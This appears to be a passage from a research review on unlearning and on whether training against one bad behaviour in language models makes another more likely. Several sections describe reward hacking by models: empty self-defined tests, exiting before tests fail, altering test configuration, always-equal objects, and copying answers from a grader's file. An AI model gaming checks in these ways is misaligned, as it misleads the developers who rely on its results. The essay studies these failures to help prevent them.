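During training with gradient ascent, the log-probability of the high band rose at first and then collapsed as the updates damaged the whole model. Under NPO, it also rose but stayed high. Neither method rewards an alternative answer to the forgotten questions. The sum-to-one constraint therefore outweighed any downward pull from shared features, at least for these likely paraphrases.

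Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the squeezing effect, but the rise alone does not show that squeezing occurred. The model originally reproduced the recorded answers when it always chose the most likely token, so the penalties initially fell on its top choices. A small penalty on a top choice raises the probability of every alternative under both proportional redistribution and the ordinary gradient. Squeezing in Ren and Sutherland's sense would also require the most likely alternatives to grow by larger factors than the others.

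Testing a model only by choosing its most likely token at each step can also hide what remains. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the new number of a bus route described in a news article. After NPO, the answer chosen this way was irrelevant, but at least one of 64 random samples contained the right number, 669. Across methods and benchmarks, the chance that at least one answer revealed the information rose sharply with the number of samples. But the retrained model also produced 669 within 64 samples, so a single revealing sample does not prove that knowledge has survived.

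### Penalizing the likely alternatives as well

If the removed probability goes to likely paraphrases, a trainer can penalize those too. Li and colleagues do this in two ways. BS-T moves a share $\lambda$ of each penalty from the recorded token to the model's $k$ most likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. BS-S samples several complete, confident responses from the model, adds them to the text to be forgotten, and applies BS-T to the enlarged set.

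With both methods, the log-probabilities of the recorded answers and the high band fell steadily. The table gives TOFU scores for Llama 3.1 8B after removing different shares of the authors. Higher scores are better for both forgetting and utility. Utility measures how well the model retains its other knowledge and its ability to write fluently.

| Training | Forgetting, 10% | Utility, 10% | Forgetting, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forgetting, 1% | Utility, 1% |
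|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| BS-T | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| BS-S | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Retrained model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

BS-S has the best forgetting score of the three unlearning methods in each case, but it beats NPO by at most 0.06. When 10 percent of the authors are removed, NPO matches the retrained model's forgetting score, yet Li and colleagues found spurious unlearning after NPO in this same setting. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether the remedy prevents spurious unlearning.

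The language model's ratings are also inconclusive. Li and colleagues report higher similarity ratings for their methods and count this as an improvement. But under their printed instructions, the judge should give 5 points to an answer with the same meaning as the one to be forgotten. On that scale, higher ratings would mean worse unlearning.

Individual answers are mixed. BS-T changed Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language to a "Taiwanese dialect", while BS-S produced a garbled sentence that named no language. When asked whether another author's books were available in languages other than English, both models still answered that the books were available in many languages, but no longer listed the languages.

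There is also a reason to doubt that BS-T works as Li and colleagues describe. If $t_v$ is the share of the penalty that falls on token $v$, one step changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_v = a\,(p_v - t_v)$$

When the top $k$ tokens hold nearly all the probability, the redirected share is spread almost exactly according to $p_v$. Its effect then cancels, just as a constant penalty has no average effect in on-policy training, leaving gradient ascent at $1-\lambda$ times its normal strength. The 8B experiments used $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k = 10$, so BS-T mostly weakened the penalty at positions with a few dominant tokens. It can suppress alternatives more effectively where the distribution is flatter. BS-S partly avoids the cancellation because it favors confident responses and can reuse them for several steps.

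Penalizing answers with a grader that recognizes the behavior suppresses it more reliably than penalizing one wording. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, samples new answers in every pass through the data and penalizes those that reveal the most of what the model is meant to forget. The penalty therefore depends on how much an answer reveals, whatever its wording. On the TOFU unlearning benchmark, the resulting model revealed almost none of this information, even in 128 samples per question.

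Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* that suppressing one token can shift its probability to a synonym. At the tokens that begin a sensitive passage, they therefore push the logits of the most likely candidates toward the same value. This prevents one synonym from becoming much more likely than the other candidates, but the model can still sample a synonym.

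Another approach is to specify where the probability should go. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on vague but relevant replacements, such as an answer saying that fans can contact a person through the usual electronic channels. After this training, Llama-2-7b-chat left out the private information in 88 percent of cases on a set of privacy questions, and its answers scored 4.94 out of 5 for fluency. One version of NPO reached 99 percent but scored only 1.12 for fluency. The 99 percent is misleading because repeated meaningless words also count as forgetting.

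### When the paraphrases fall too

In Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments, rephrasings of the rejected responses became less likely along with the responses themselves. Shared features and other effects lowered the rephrasings' probability by more than any gain from the probability removed from the rejected responses.

The starting probabilities may explain much of the difference from Li and colleagues' results. A memorized answer starts with a high probability, so penalizing it can free a lot of probability for other outputs, and its closest alternatives are often paraphrases. A rejected response from a preference dataset is usually improbable, so penalizing it frees very little probability for its paraphrases, but can still push their probability down strongly through shared features.

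Xu and colleagues' token-level analysis suggests that the strength of the training also matters. In a Llama 2 example with several plausible next tokens, NPO made the original second choice the most likely token, which could still reveal private information. Gradient ascent went further and scattered the probability over random tokens. In a Gemma model with one dominant token, the probability also spread over random tokens, but no plausible alternative took over first.

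A penalty can also lower the probability of answers the model should retain. *GONE* (2026) compares the probabilities of forgotten and retained answers in LLaMA-3-8B on direct, rephrased, inverted and multi-step reasoning questions. Its measure of separation is 0.5 when the two kinds of answer are indistinguishable and 1 when every forgotten answer is less likely than every retained one.

For NPO, this measure rose from 0.553 to 0.683 across the question types, so the suppression was weak but extended beyond the original wording. For gradient ascent, it was 0.111 on direct questions, because the answers the model should have kept had mostly become less likely than the forgotten ones. The penalty had spread through shared features well beyond the unwanted behavior.

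### Penalized text can remain in the model

To make a text improbable, a model may have to store information about it. *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) describes an early test of whether this information could later make the text more likely. Roger used DPO to teach the small model Pythia-160M to avoid 2,560 random passwords after the word "regular". He then trained it to produce 95 percent of these passwords after the word "reverse" and measured the probability of the other 5 percent, which training had only ever penalized.

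The likelihood of these held-out passwords peaked at an average of 13 percent above what guessing would produce. The effect appeared consistently in eight runs, but it required freezing half of the network's layers and occurred in only some of the models he tried. Rewarding some of the penalized passwords had apparently raised the likelihood of the others through features they shared. The requirement that probabilities sum to one cannot explain this, because it does not favor these passwords over other random ones.

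Later studies found much stronger recovery of penalized text, but the models had already learned that text in ordinary training. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) reports that a small amount of public information can make an unlearned model produce forgotten text again, even if the information does not contain that text. This is evidence that penalties can leave existing knowledge in place, not that models learn new text from being penalized for it.

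Yoon, Hong and colleagues (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, 2026) investigated which features drive the recovery. They made Llama-2-7b-chat forget ten TOFU authors and then trained it further on one of two harmless sets. One set contained other questions about the forgotten authors, and the other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions about names.

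After 50 steps of gradient ascent, further training on the same authors did not bring back any of the forgotten names, but training on similarly worded questions about other authors brought names back after a few updates. The suppression had apparently become tied to the form of the question, so training the model to answer questions of that form again also restored the names.

Rewording the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning reduced this recovery, sped up forgetting, and did less damage to the model's other abilities. This is probably because the reworded questions have little in common except the information they ask for, so their combined penalties fall less on any one sentence pattern.

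## Can suppressing one bad behavior make an unseen one more likely?

Unlearning can leave a paraphrase of the unwanted answer more likely than before. A broader worry is that training against one known bad behavior, A, makes a different bad behavior, B, more likely, although B never appeared during training and nobody has judged it. The argument has five premises:

1. The probability taken from A must go to other outputs.
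2. Some of it reaches outputs that training never sampled.
3. Some of those outputs are bad.
4. Their probability rises enough to matter.
5. Later training does not catch them.

Premise 1 is true because probabilities sum to one. Premise 2 is usually true, although squeezing can make unsampled outputs less likely when the penalty falls on an unlikely output. Premise 3 is true in the weak sense that every harmful string has some probability. The argument needs a stronger version, because doubling a harmful string's probability from $10^{-40}$ has no consequence. Most of the disagreement is therefore about premises 4 and 5.

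### How far the sum-to-one constraint can raise B

Suppose behavior A makes up a share $m$ of a model's outputs to a prompt. If training removes A completely and the other outputs keep the same relative probabilities, each becomes more likely by a factor of $1/(1-m)$. This is the largest increase possible when training lowers only the penalized logit.

| Share of A before training | Largest factor for other outputs | An output that started at one in a million |
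|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 in a million |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 in a million |
| 50% | 2 | 2 in a million |
| 90% | 10 | 10 in a million |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 in a thousand |

The bound applies to each prompt separately. A behavior that makes up half of all outputs may appear in nearly every output on some prompts and in none on others. On prompts where it is nearly universal, suppressing it can multiply the probability of the remaining outputs by a very large factor, though that probability starts out very small.

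A prompt might have three possible outputs: bad behavior A at 50 percent, a good answer at 49 percent, and an unseen bad behavior B at 1 percent. If training removes A and the good answer rises to 98 percent, B's probability doubles to 2 percent, but the total probability of bad behavior falls from 51 to 2 percent.

Under proportional redistribution, removing a bad behavior can never increase the total. If B has probability $b$, the total goes from $m+b$ to $b/(1-m)$, and the difference is

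$$(m+b) - \frac{b}{1-m} = \frac{m\,(1-m-b)}{1-m}$$

This is positive as long as some good output has probability. Removing A can still increase the expected harm if B is more harmful than A. In the example, the expected harm rises only if one instance of B is more than 50 times as harmful as one of A. In general, the threshold is one divided by B's probability after the removal, so a rarer substitute has to be more harmful to outweigh the benefit.

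Squeezing changes these numbers considerably. Suppose each of the three outputs has its own logit, and training applies small penalties to A along the ordinary gradient until A falls to 1 percent. B first rises by less than a thousandth of its value, then falls to about 0.2 percent, whereas proportional redistribution would have raised it to 1.98 percent. The good answer ends up with almost all the probability because it starts 49 times as likely as B.

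If B and the good answer swap starting shares, the same calculation leaves B at 98.8 percent and the good answer at 0.2 percent, so total bad behavior rises from 99 to 99.8 percent. Squeezing thus makes an unseen B less likely when a good answer is the most likely alternative to A, and more likely when B is. But a behavior that starts at 49 percent is unlikely to have gone unseen, so the second case applies more to known alternatives than to hidden ones.

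Shared features can break the bound in either direction. If B depends on the same features as A, a penalty on A also lowers B. If the update moves the network's hidden vectors toward B, B can gain far more than $1/(1-m)$ allows, because outputs other than A also lose probability. In the safety training that Razin and colleagues studied, training on pairs in which both responses were refusals was enough to make refusals less common. The size of this effect depends on the network and the data, and no general formula limits it as the table limits redistribution.

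### Three causes that behave differently over time

B can become more likely because probabilities must sum to one, because of shared features, or because B is rewarded once the model samples it. The sum-to-one constraint stops contributing once A has no probability left to redistribute. Shared features raise B's probability only while training continues to penalize A or change something else B depends on. Only reward compounds without further penalties on A, because each rewarded sample of B makes another more likely.

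Suppose only B and a good answer remain, and a faulty grader gives B one point and the good answer none. With exact gradients and separate logits, B's probability $p$ grows at a rate of $2p^2(1-p)^2$ per unit of training time (the number of steps times the step size). B therefore grows almost four times as fast at 2 percent as at 1 percent. The time until B takes over is roughly proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is its starting probability. If the constraint doubled that probability, B would take over in about half the time, even if the doubling were too small to matter by itself.

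Reward can also make an unseen behavior common when no other behavior is suppressed. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader ran a test function that the model could define itself, so an empty test earned the same reward as a correct solution. The measured rate of this exploit was 0.0 percent before reinforcement learning with GRPO and between 42 and 55 percent afterward, depending on the instructions that preceded the problem. One of those instructions explicitly forbade such exploits. A rise in an exploit that was absent from an initial test is therefore not evidence that a penalty on another behavior caused it.

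### What theory predicts for improbable outputs

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed which outputs gain probability when the reward is wrong about some of them. Their model is a linear softmax policy, in which every output has a fixed feature vector and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the trained weights. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in infinitely small steps, for a single prompt. If the feature vectors are at right angles and have length 1, the logit of output $y$ changes at the rate

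$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. An output with almost no probability therefore barely moves its own logit, whatever reward it would earn. With other feature vectors, $y$ also receives a push from every output that resembles it.

One of their results compares training on two reward functions that agree everywhere except on a set $Z$ of outputs. The two trained models stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other up to time $T$, meaning that no event differs in probability by more than $\epsilon$, provided that the initial probability of $Z$ is at most

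$$\frac{2\,\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10L^2T}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest disagreement between the rewards and $L$ is the length of the longest feature vector. So if B is improbable enough at the start, even a grader that mistakenly rewards B hardly changes the outcome within that time. This counts strongly against premise 4, and it doesn't depend on which outputs happen to be sampled, because an exact gradient takes every output into account.

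However, the guarantee weakens quickly with time. With $L = 1$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it covers a set with probability up to $4.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for $T = 1$, but only up to about $2 \times 10^{-11}$ for $T = 2$. The result does not rule out B taking over in a longer run.

Shang and colleagues also prove that likely outputs with mediocre rewards gain probability. In one of their simulations, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best one, it gains nearly all the probability, and the best output becomes even rarer for a time. Training then stalls. The stall lasts longer if the best output starts out rarer, and there is no limit to how long it can last. When the researchers lower the mediocre output's reward to −1, the probability moves directly to the best output.

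They present this as a benefit, since a mistaken penalty on a mediocre answer can speed up learning. But the mathematics is the same if the output with the highest reward is an exploit. Let A be a common behavior with a mediocre reward and B a rare exploit with the top reward. As long as A earns its mediocre reward, it attracts probability and delays B. Penalizing A can let B take over much sooner. This is the clearest theoretical case for the worry, but it assumes that everything other than A and B earns less than the initial average. If a common good answer also earns a high reward, it can attract the probability in A's place.

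The attraction to likely outputs also appears in real language models. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. When each instruction earned half a point, the model sometimes learned only the one it already followed more often, whereas a reward for following both could teach it both. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes a similar pattern in small text-based grid worlds. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters settled on strategies that earned reward early, before they had discovered safer ones, and an entropy bonus did not solve the problem. In both cases, the model already produced the favored behavior fairly often. These results suggest a delay before training favors a B that was truly rare at the start.

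### Runs in which one exploit followed another

Some experiments appear to show directly that suppressing one exploit leads to a new one. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to reply as a counselor or to write stories, using a reward model for each task. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent responses and could propose one new penalty for a habit that seemed to raise the reward model's scores. A judge then checked every response against the list of penalties, and each match lowered the reward by half a point.

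The second model added 20 penalties to the counseling list, the first at step 5 and the last at step 187. It added one for asking several questions at once at step 37, one for offering a menu of options at step 97, and one for excessive dashes at step 152. This sequence could mean that each penalty pushed the model toward a new habit, but it could equally mean that the habits developed side by side and the second model added penalties for them one at a time, since it could add only one per round.

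A comparison with training on the reward model alone supports the second reading. Without penalties, over 90 percent of replies showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two under the evolving penalties. Late in training, the model trained with penalties also scored higher on an external counseling benchmark (3.84 versus 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 6). So the habits appeared even without penalties, and whatever replaced them was less damaging, as measured by this benchmark. The counts for both runs exclude habits that were not on the list.

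The same researchers then tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply showed none of the listed habits and the rejected reply showed at least one. When they trained the counselor again with the new reward model, benchmark scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. This time the second language model listed mostly different habits. That fits substitution better than the growing list does, but Baldo and colleagues do not report how common the new habits were in the earlier runs, so it is unclear whether any had been absent then.

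In a more controlled test, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026, *Which Loopholes Get Found?*) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, with another language model as the only judge of the answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, they measured how often the starting model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates together and by the 256 responses in a training step to get what they call exposure, the expected number of rewarded samples per step.

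In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, the pattern with the highest exposure became established first. The number of steps this took was close to inversely proportional to exposure, much as the $1/p$ calculation suggests.

Lyu and colleagues repeated two of these runs with a rule that rejected the winning pattern from the start, keeping everything else the same, including the judge and the starting model. In both runs another pattern took over, with delays of only 10 and 20 steps. Exposure correctly predicted the substitute in one run. In the other, the third-ranked pattern took over, partly because the judge accepted the expected winner barely more often than it accepted the model's ordinary answers.

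These two runs are the best evidence that blocking one exploit can lead a model to use another. But the starting model could already produce the substitutes, because the researchers had planted all 14 patterns by fine-tuning it on examples, with each pattern in 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of them. They planted the patterns because they were otherwise too rare, with only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model showing any of them. Three runs without planted patterns led to no exploitation within 300 steps.

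The sum-to-one constraint can explain very little of the takeover, because removing a pattern that makes up about 4 percent of outputs multiplies the probabilities of the others by only about 1.04. The substitutes grew because the judge rewarded them and the rule had eliminated a pattern that was growing faster. One exploit can also replace another without any intervention. In three of four further runs with two planted patterns, the second displaced the first because the judge accepted it more often.

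These measurements also allow a rough test of premise 4. Without planting, exposure was about 70 times too low for any pattern to take hold, even if the judge accepted every instance. For the constraint alone to raise exposure that much, training would have to remove a behavior that made up about 98.6 percent of all outputs. An exploit can reach that share after taking over a run, but its rise would already have lowered the probability of the other outputs by a similar factor, so removing it would mostly restore their earlier probabilities.

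Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, blocked exploits in a model that already used them. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on programming tasks with three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, exit before the tests fail, or change the test configuration. At about step 180, roughly 40 percent of the model's programs passed the flawed tests while failing nearly all of the complete ones. They then copied the model and closed a different pair of loopholes for each copy.

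Sixty steps later, the remaining loophole accounted for 85 to 91 percent of exploits in each copy and for 61, 54 or 49 percent of all programs, depending on the loophole. Proportional redistribution alone cannot raise its share of programs that high. If all exploits together make up 40 percent of programs and two of them vanish, the third ends up at 40 percent at most. The rest of the rise must have another cause, most likely the reward that this exploit continued to earn.

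Exploits were already increasing when the loopholes closed, so some of the rise would have happened anyway. Beigi and colleagues do not report how often the model used each exploit before the switch, so the remaining exploit may have been common or rare in each case. It is unlikely to have been new, because the model had already trained for 180 steps with all three loopholes open.

The substitute can also be a general tendency. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and subtracted reward for every token to counter the usual drift toward long answers. The answers became shorter but also more confident, and the model answered fewer open factual questions correctly, although its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. When the model was trained without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy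 stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to earn reward had shifted from length to confidence. At least part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. A short answer has less room for qualifications, so it sounds more confident even if confidence earns no extra reward. That would be a case of shared features. Under either explanation, the model could already produce overconfident answers, and the penalty made them more common.

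In other attempts to suppress exploits, no new exploit visibly replaced the old ones. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for exploits in reinforcement learning, a flat penalty on detected exploits let the true reward recover and keep improving throughout training. A new exploit that displaced correct solutions would have lowered the true reward. Removing all examples of exploits from the earlier fine-tuning data also worked, keeping exploits near zero for the whole run.

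In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from four companies on tasks with tempting shortcuts, then closed some of the shortcuts. The rate of exploits fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 percent, and the models solved as many tasks as before. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had copied the answers from a file that belonged to the grader, and it solved the task honestly once it could no longer reach the file. This is weaker evidence about training, because the models' weights did not change and so the models had little opportunity to learn new exploits from reward.

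### Whether later training catches the substitute

As B becomes more likely, it also appears in more samples, where training can penalize it. A group of eight responses has a 15 percent chance of containing B if B's probability is 2 percent, and an 83 percent chance if it is 20 percent. A large rise on the training prompts is therefore hard to miss, but a small one is easier to overlook and can still matter after release. If B's probability goes from one in a million to two in a million, a billion requests will produce it about 2,000 times instead of 1,000.

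Sampling B helps only if the grader recognizes it as bad. In the experiments of Lyu, Beigi and their colleagues, the grader rewarded outputs it should have penalized, so sampling them made them more likely. Evolving penalties address this by updating the grader during the run, but with a delay. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" at first rose just as it did without penalties, and stopped rising only after an explicit penalty was added. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can react only to what the model already writes. Penalizing visible signs of misconduct can also reward a model for hiding the misconduct.

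Developers may also fail to notice B because they test a repaired reward model on a fixed collection of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a collection can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the true reward of every response in it is known. The difference appears only in the responses a model produces after training on the repaired reward. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for removing a bias from preference training, and none came with the evidence needed to make this distinction. They recommend measuring other tendencies, such as confidence and flattery, in the outputs of at least two models optimized with the repaired reward.

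A KL penalty can limit the rise in B even if nobody has thought of B. In the three-output example, suppose A earns $\beta$ less reward than the other two outputs, which earn the same, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. At the optimum, B rises to 1.5 percent instead of 2, but A remains at 27 percent. The limit is much looser once B earns reward. If B earns one point more than the good answer, its probability relative to that answer can grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, about 500 million for $\beta = 0.05$. In a finite training run, the penalty can still help by slowing B's growth.

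Zhao, Wu and colleagues measured the benefit and the cost in their experiment with the self-defined tests. The table gives the share of problems solved and the share of responses with the exploit, in percent:

| Training | Solved, training prompt | Exploit, training prompt | Solved, prompt forbidding exploits | Exploit, prompt forbidding exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 0.0 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
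| GRPO | 45.4 | 49.8 | 44.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 40.7 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularization | 44.2 | 0.2 | 44.9 | 0.0 |

The ordinary KL penalty, with a weight of 0.05, kept the exploit at zero but lost most of the improvement, raising accuracy on the training prompt by 2.7 points instead of 7.4. The last row shows the paper's own variant, which trains the model under an instruction to act as a programmer and applies the KL penalty only to answers the model gives without any such instruction. This kept nearly all of the gain with almost no exploitation. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was as high as 6.3 points, so the differences in accuracy are much less certain than the differences in exploitation.

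Another approach is to look for rare bad outputs before they become common. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, take this approach because ordinary reinforcement learning seldom samples rare outputs and therefore seldom penalizes them directly. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce the outputs that the first one should avoid. The second model aims at a distribution in which each output $y$ has a probability proportional to

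$$\pi(y)\,e^{-k\,r(y)}$$

where $\pi$ is the first model, $r$ the reward and $k$ a positive constant. Suppose B has a probability of 0.0001 and a reward of −1, while everything else has a reward of 0. With $k = 10$, B makes up 69 percent of this distribution, so a handful of samples is enough to find it.

RePULSe then applies negative updates to these samples, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the first model's own outputs. Since the target distribution contains $\pi$, the search follows the first model as it changes and concentrates on the bad outputs that are currently most likely. If penalizing A has made B more likely, the search samples B more often. The second model's training objective also favors covering many kinds of bad output over finding the single worst one. Sampling from two models takes about twice as much computation per step, so in the main comparisons RePULSe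 made half as many updates as the other methods. It still achieved a better balance between average reward and the probability of bad outputs, and the resulting models were more resistant to adversarial prompts.

RePULSe applies its negative updates to outputs that the first model would rarely produce, which is where squeezing is most widespread. The ordinary reinforcement learning that runs alongside these updates can correct some of their side effects. RePULSe searches for B only if the reward model marks it as bad. If the reward model gives B a high score instead, the reinforcement learning will make B more likely whenever the first model samples it.
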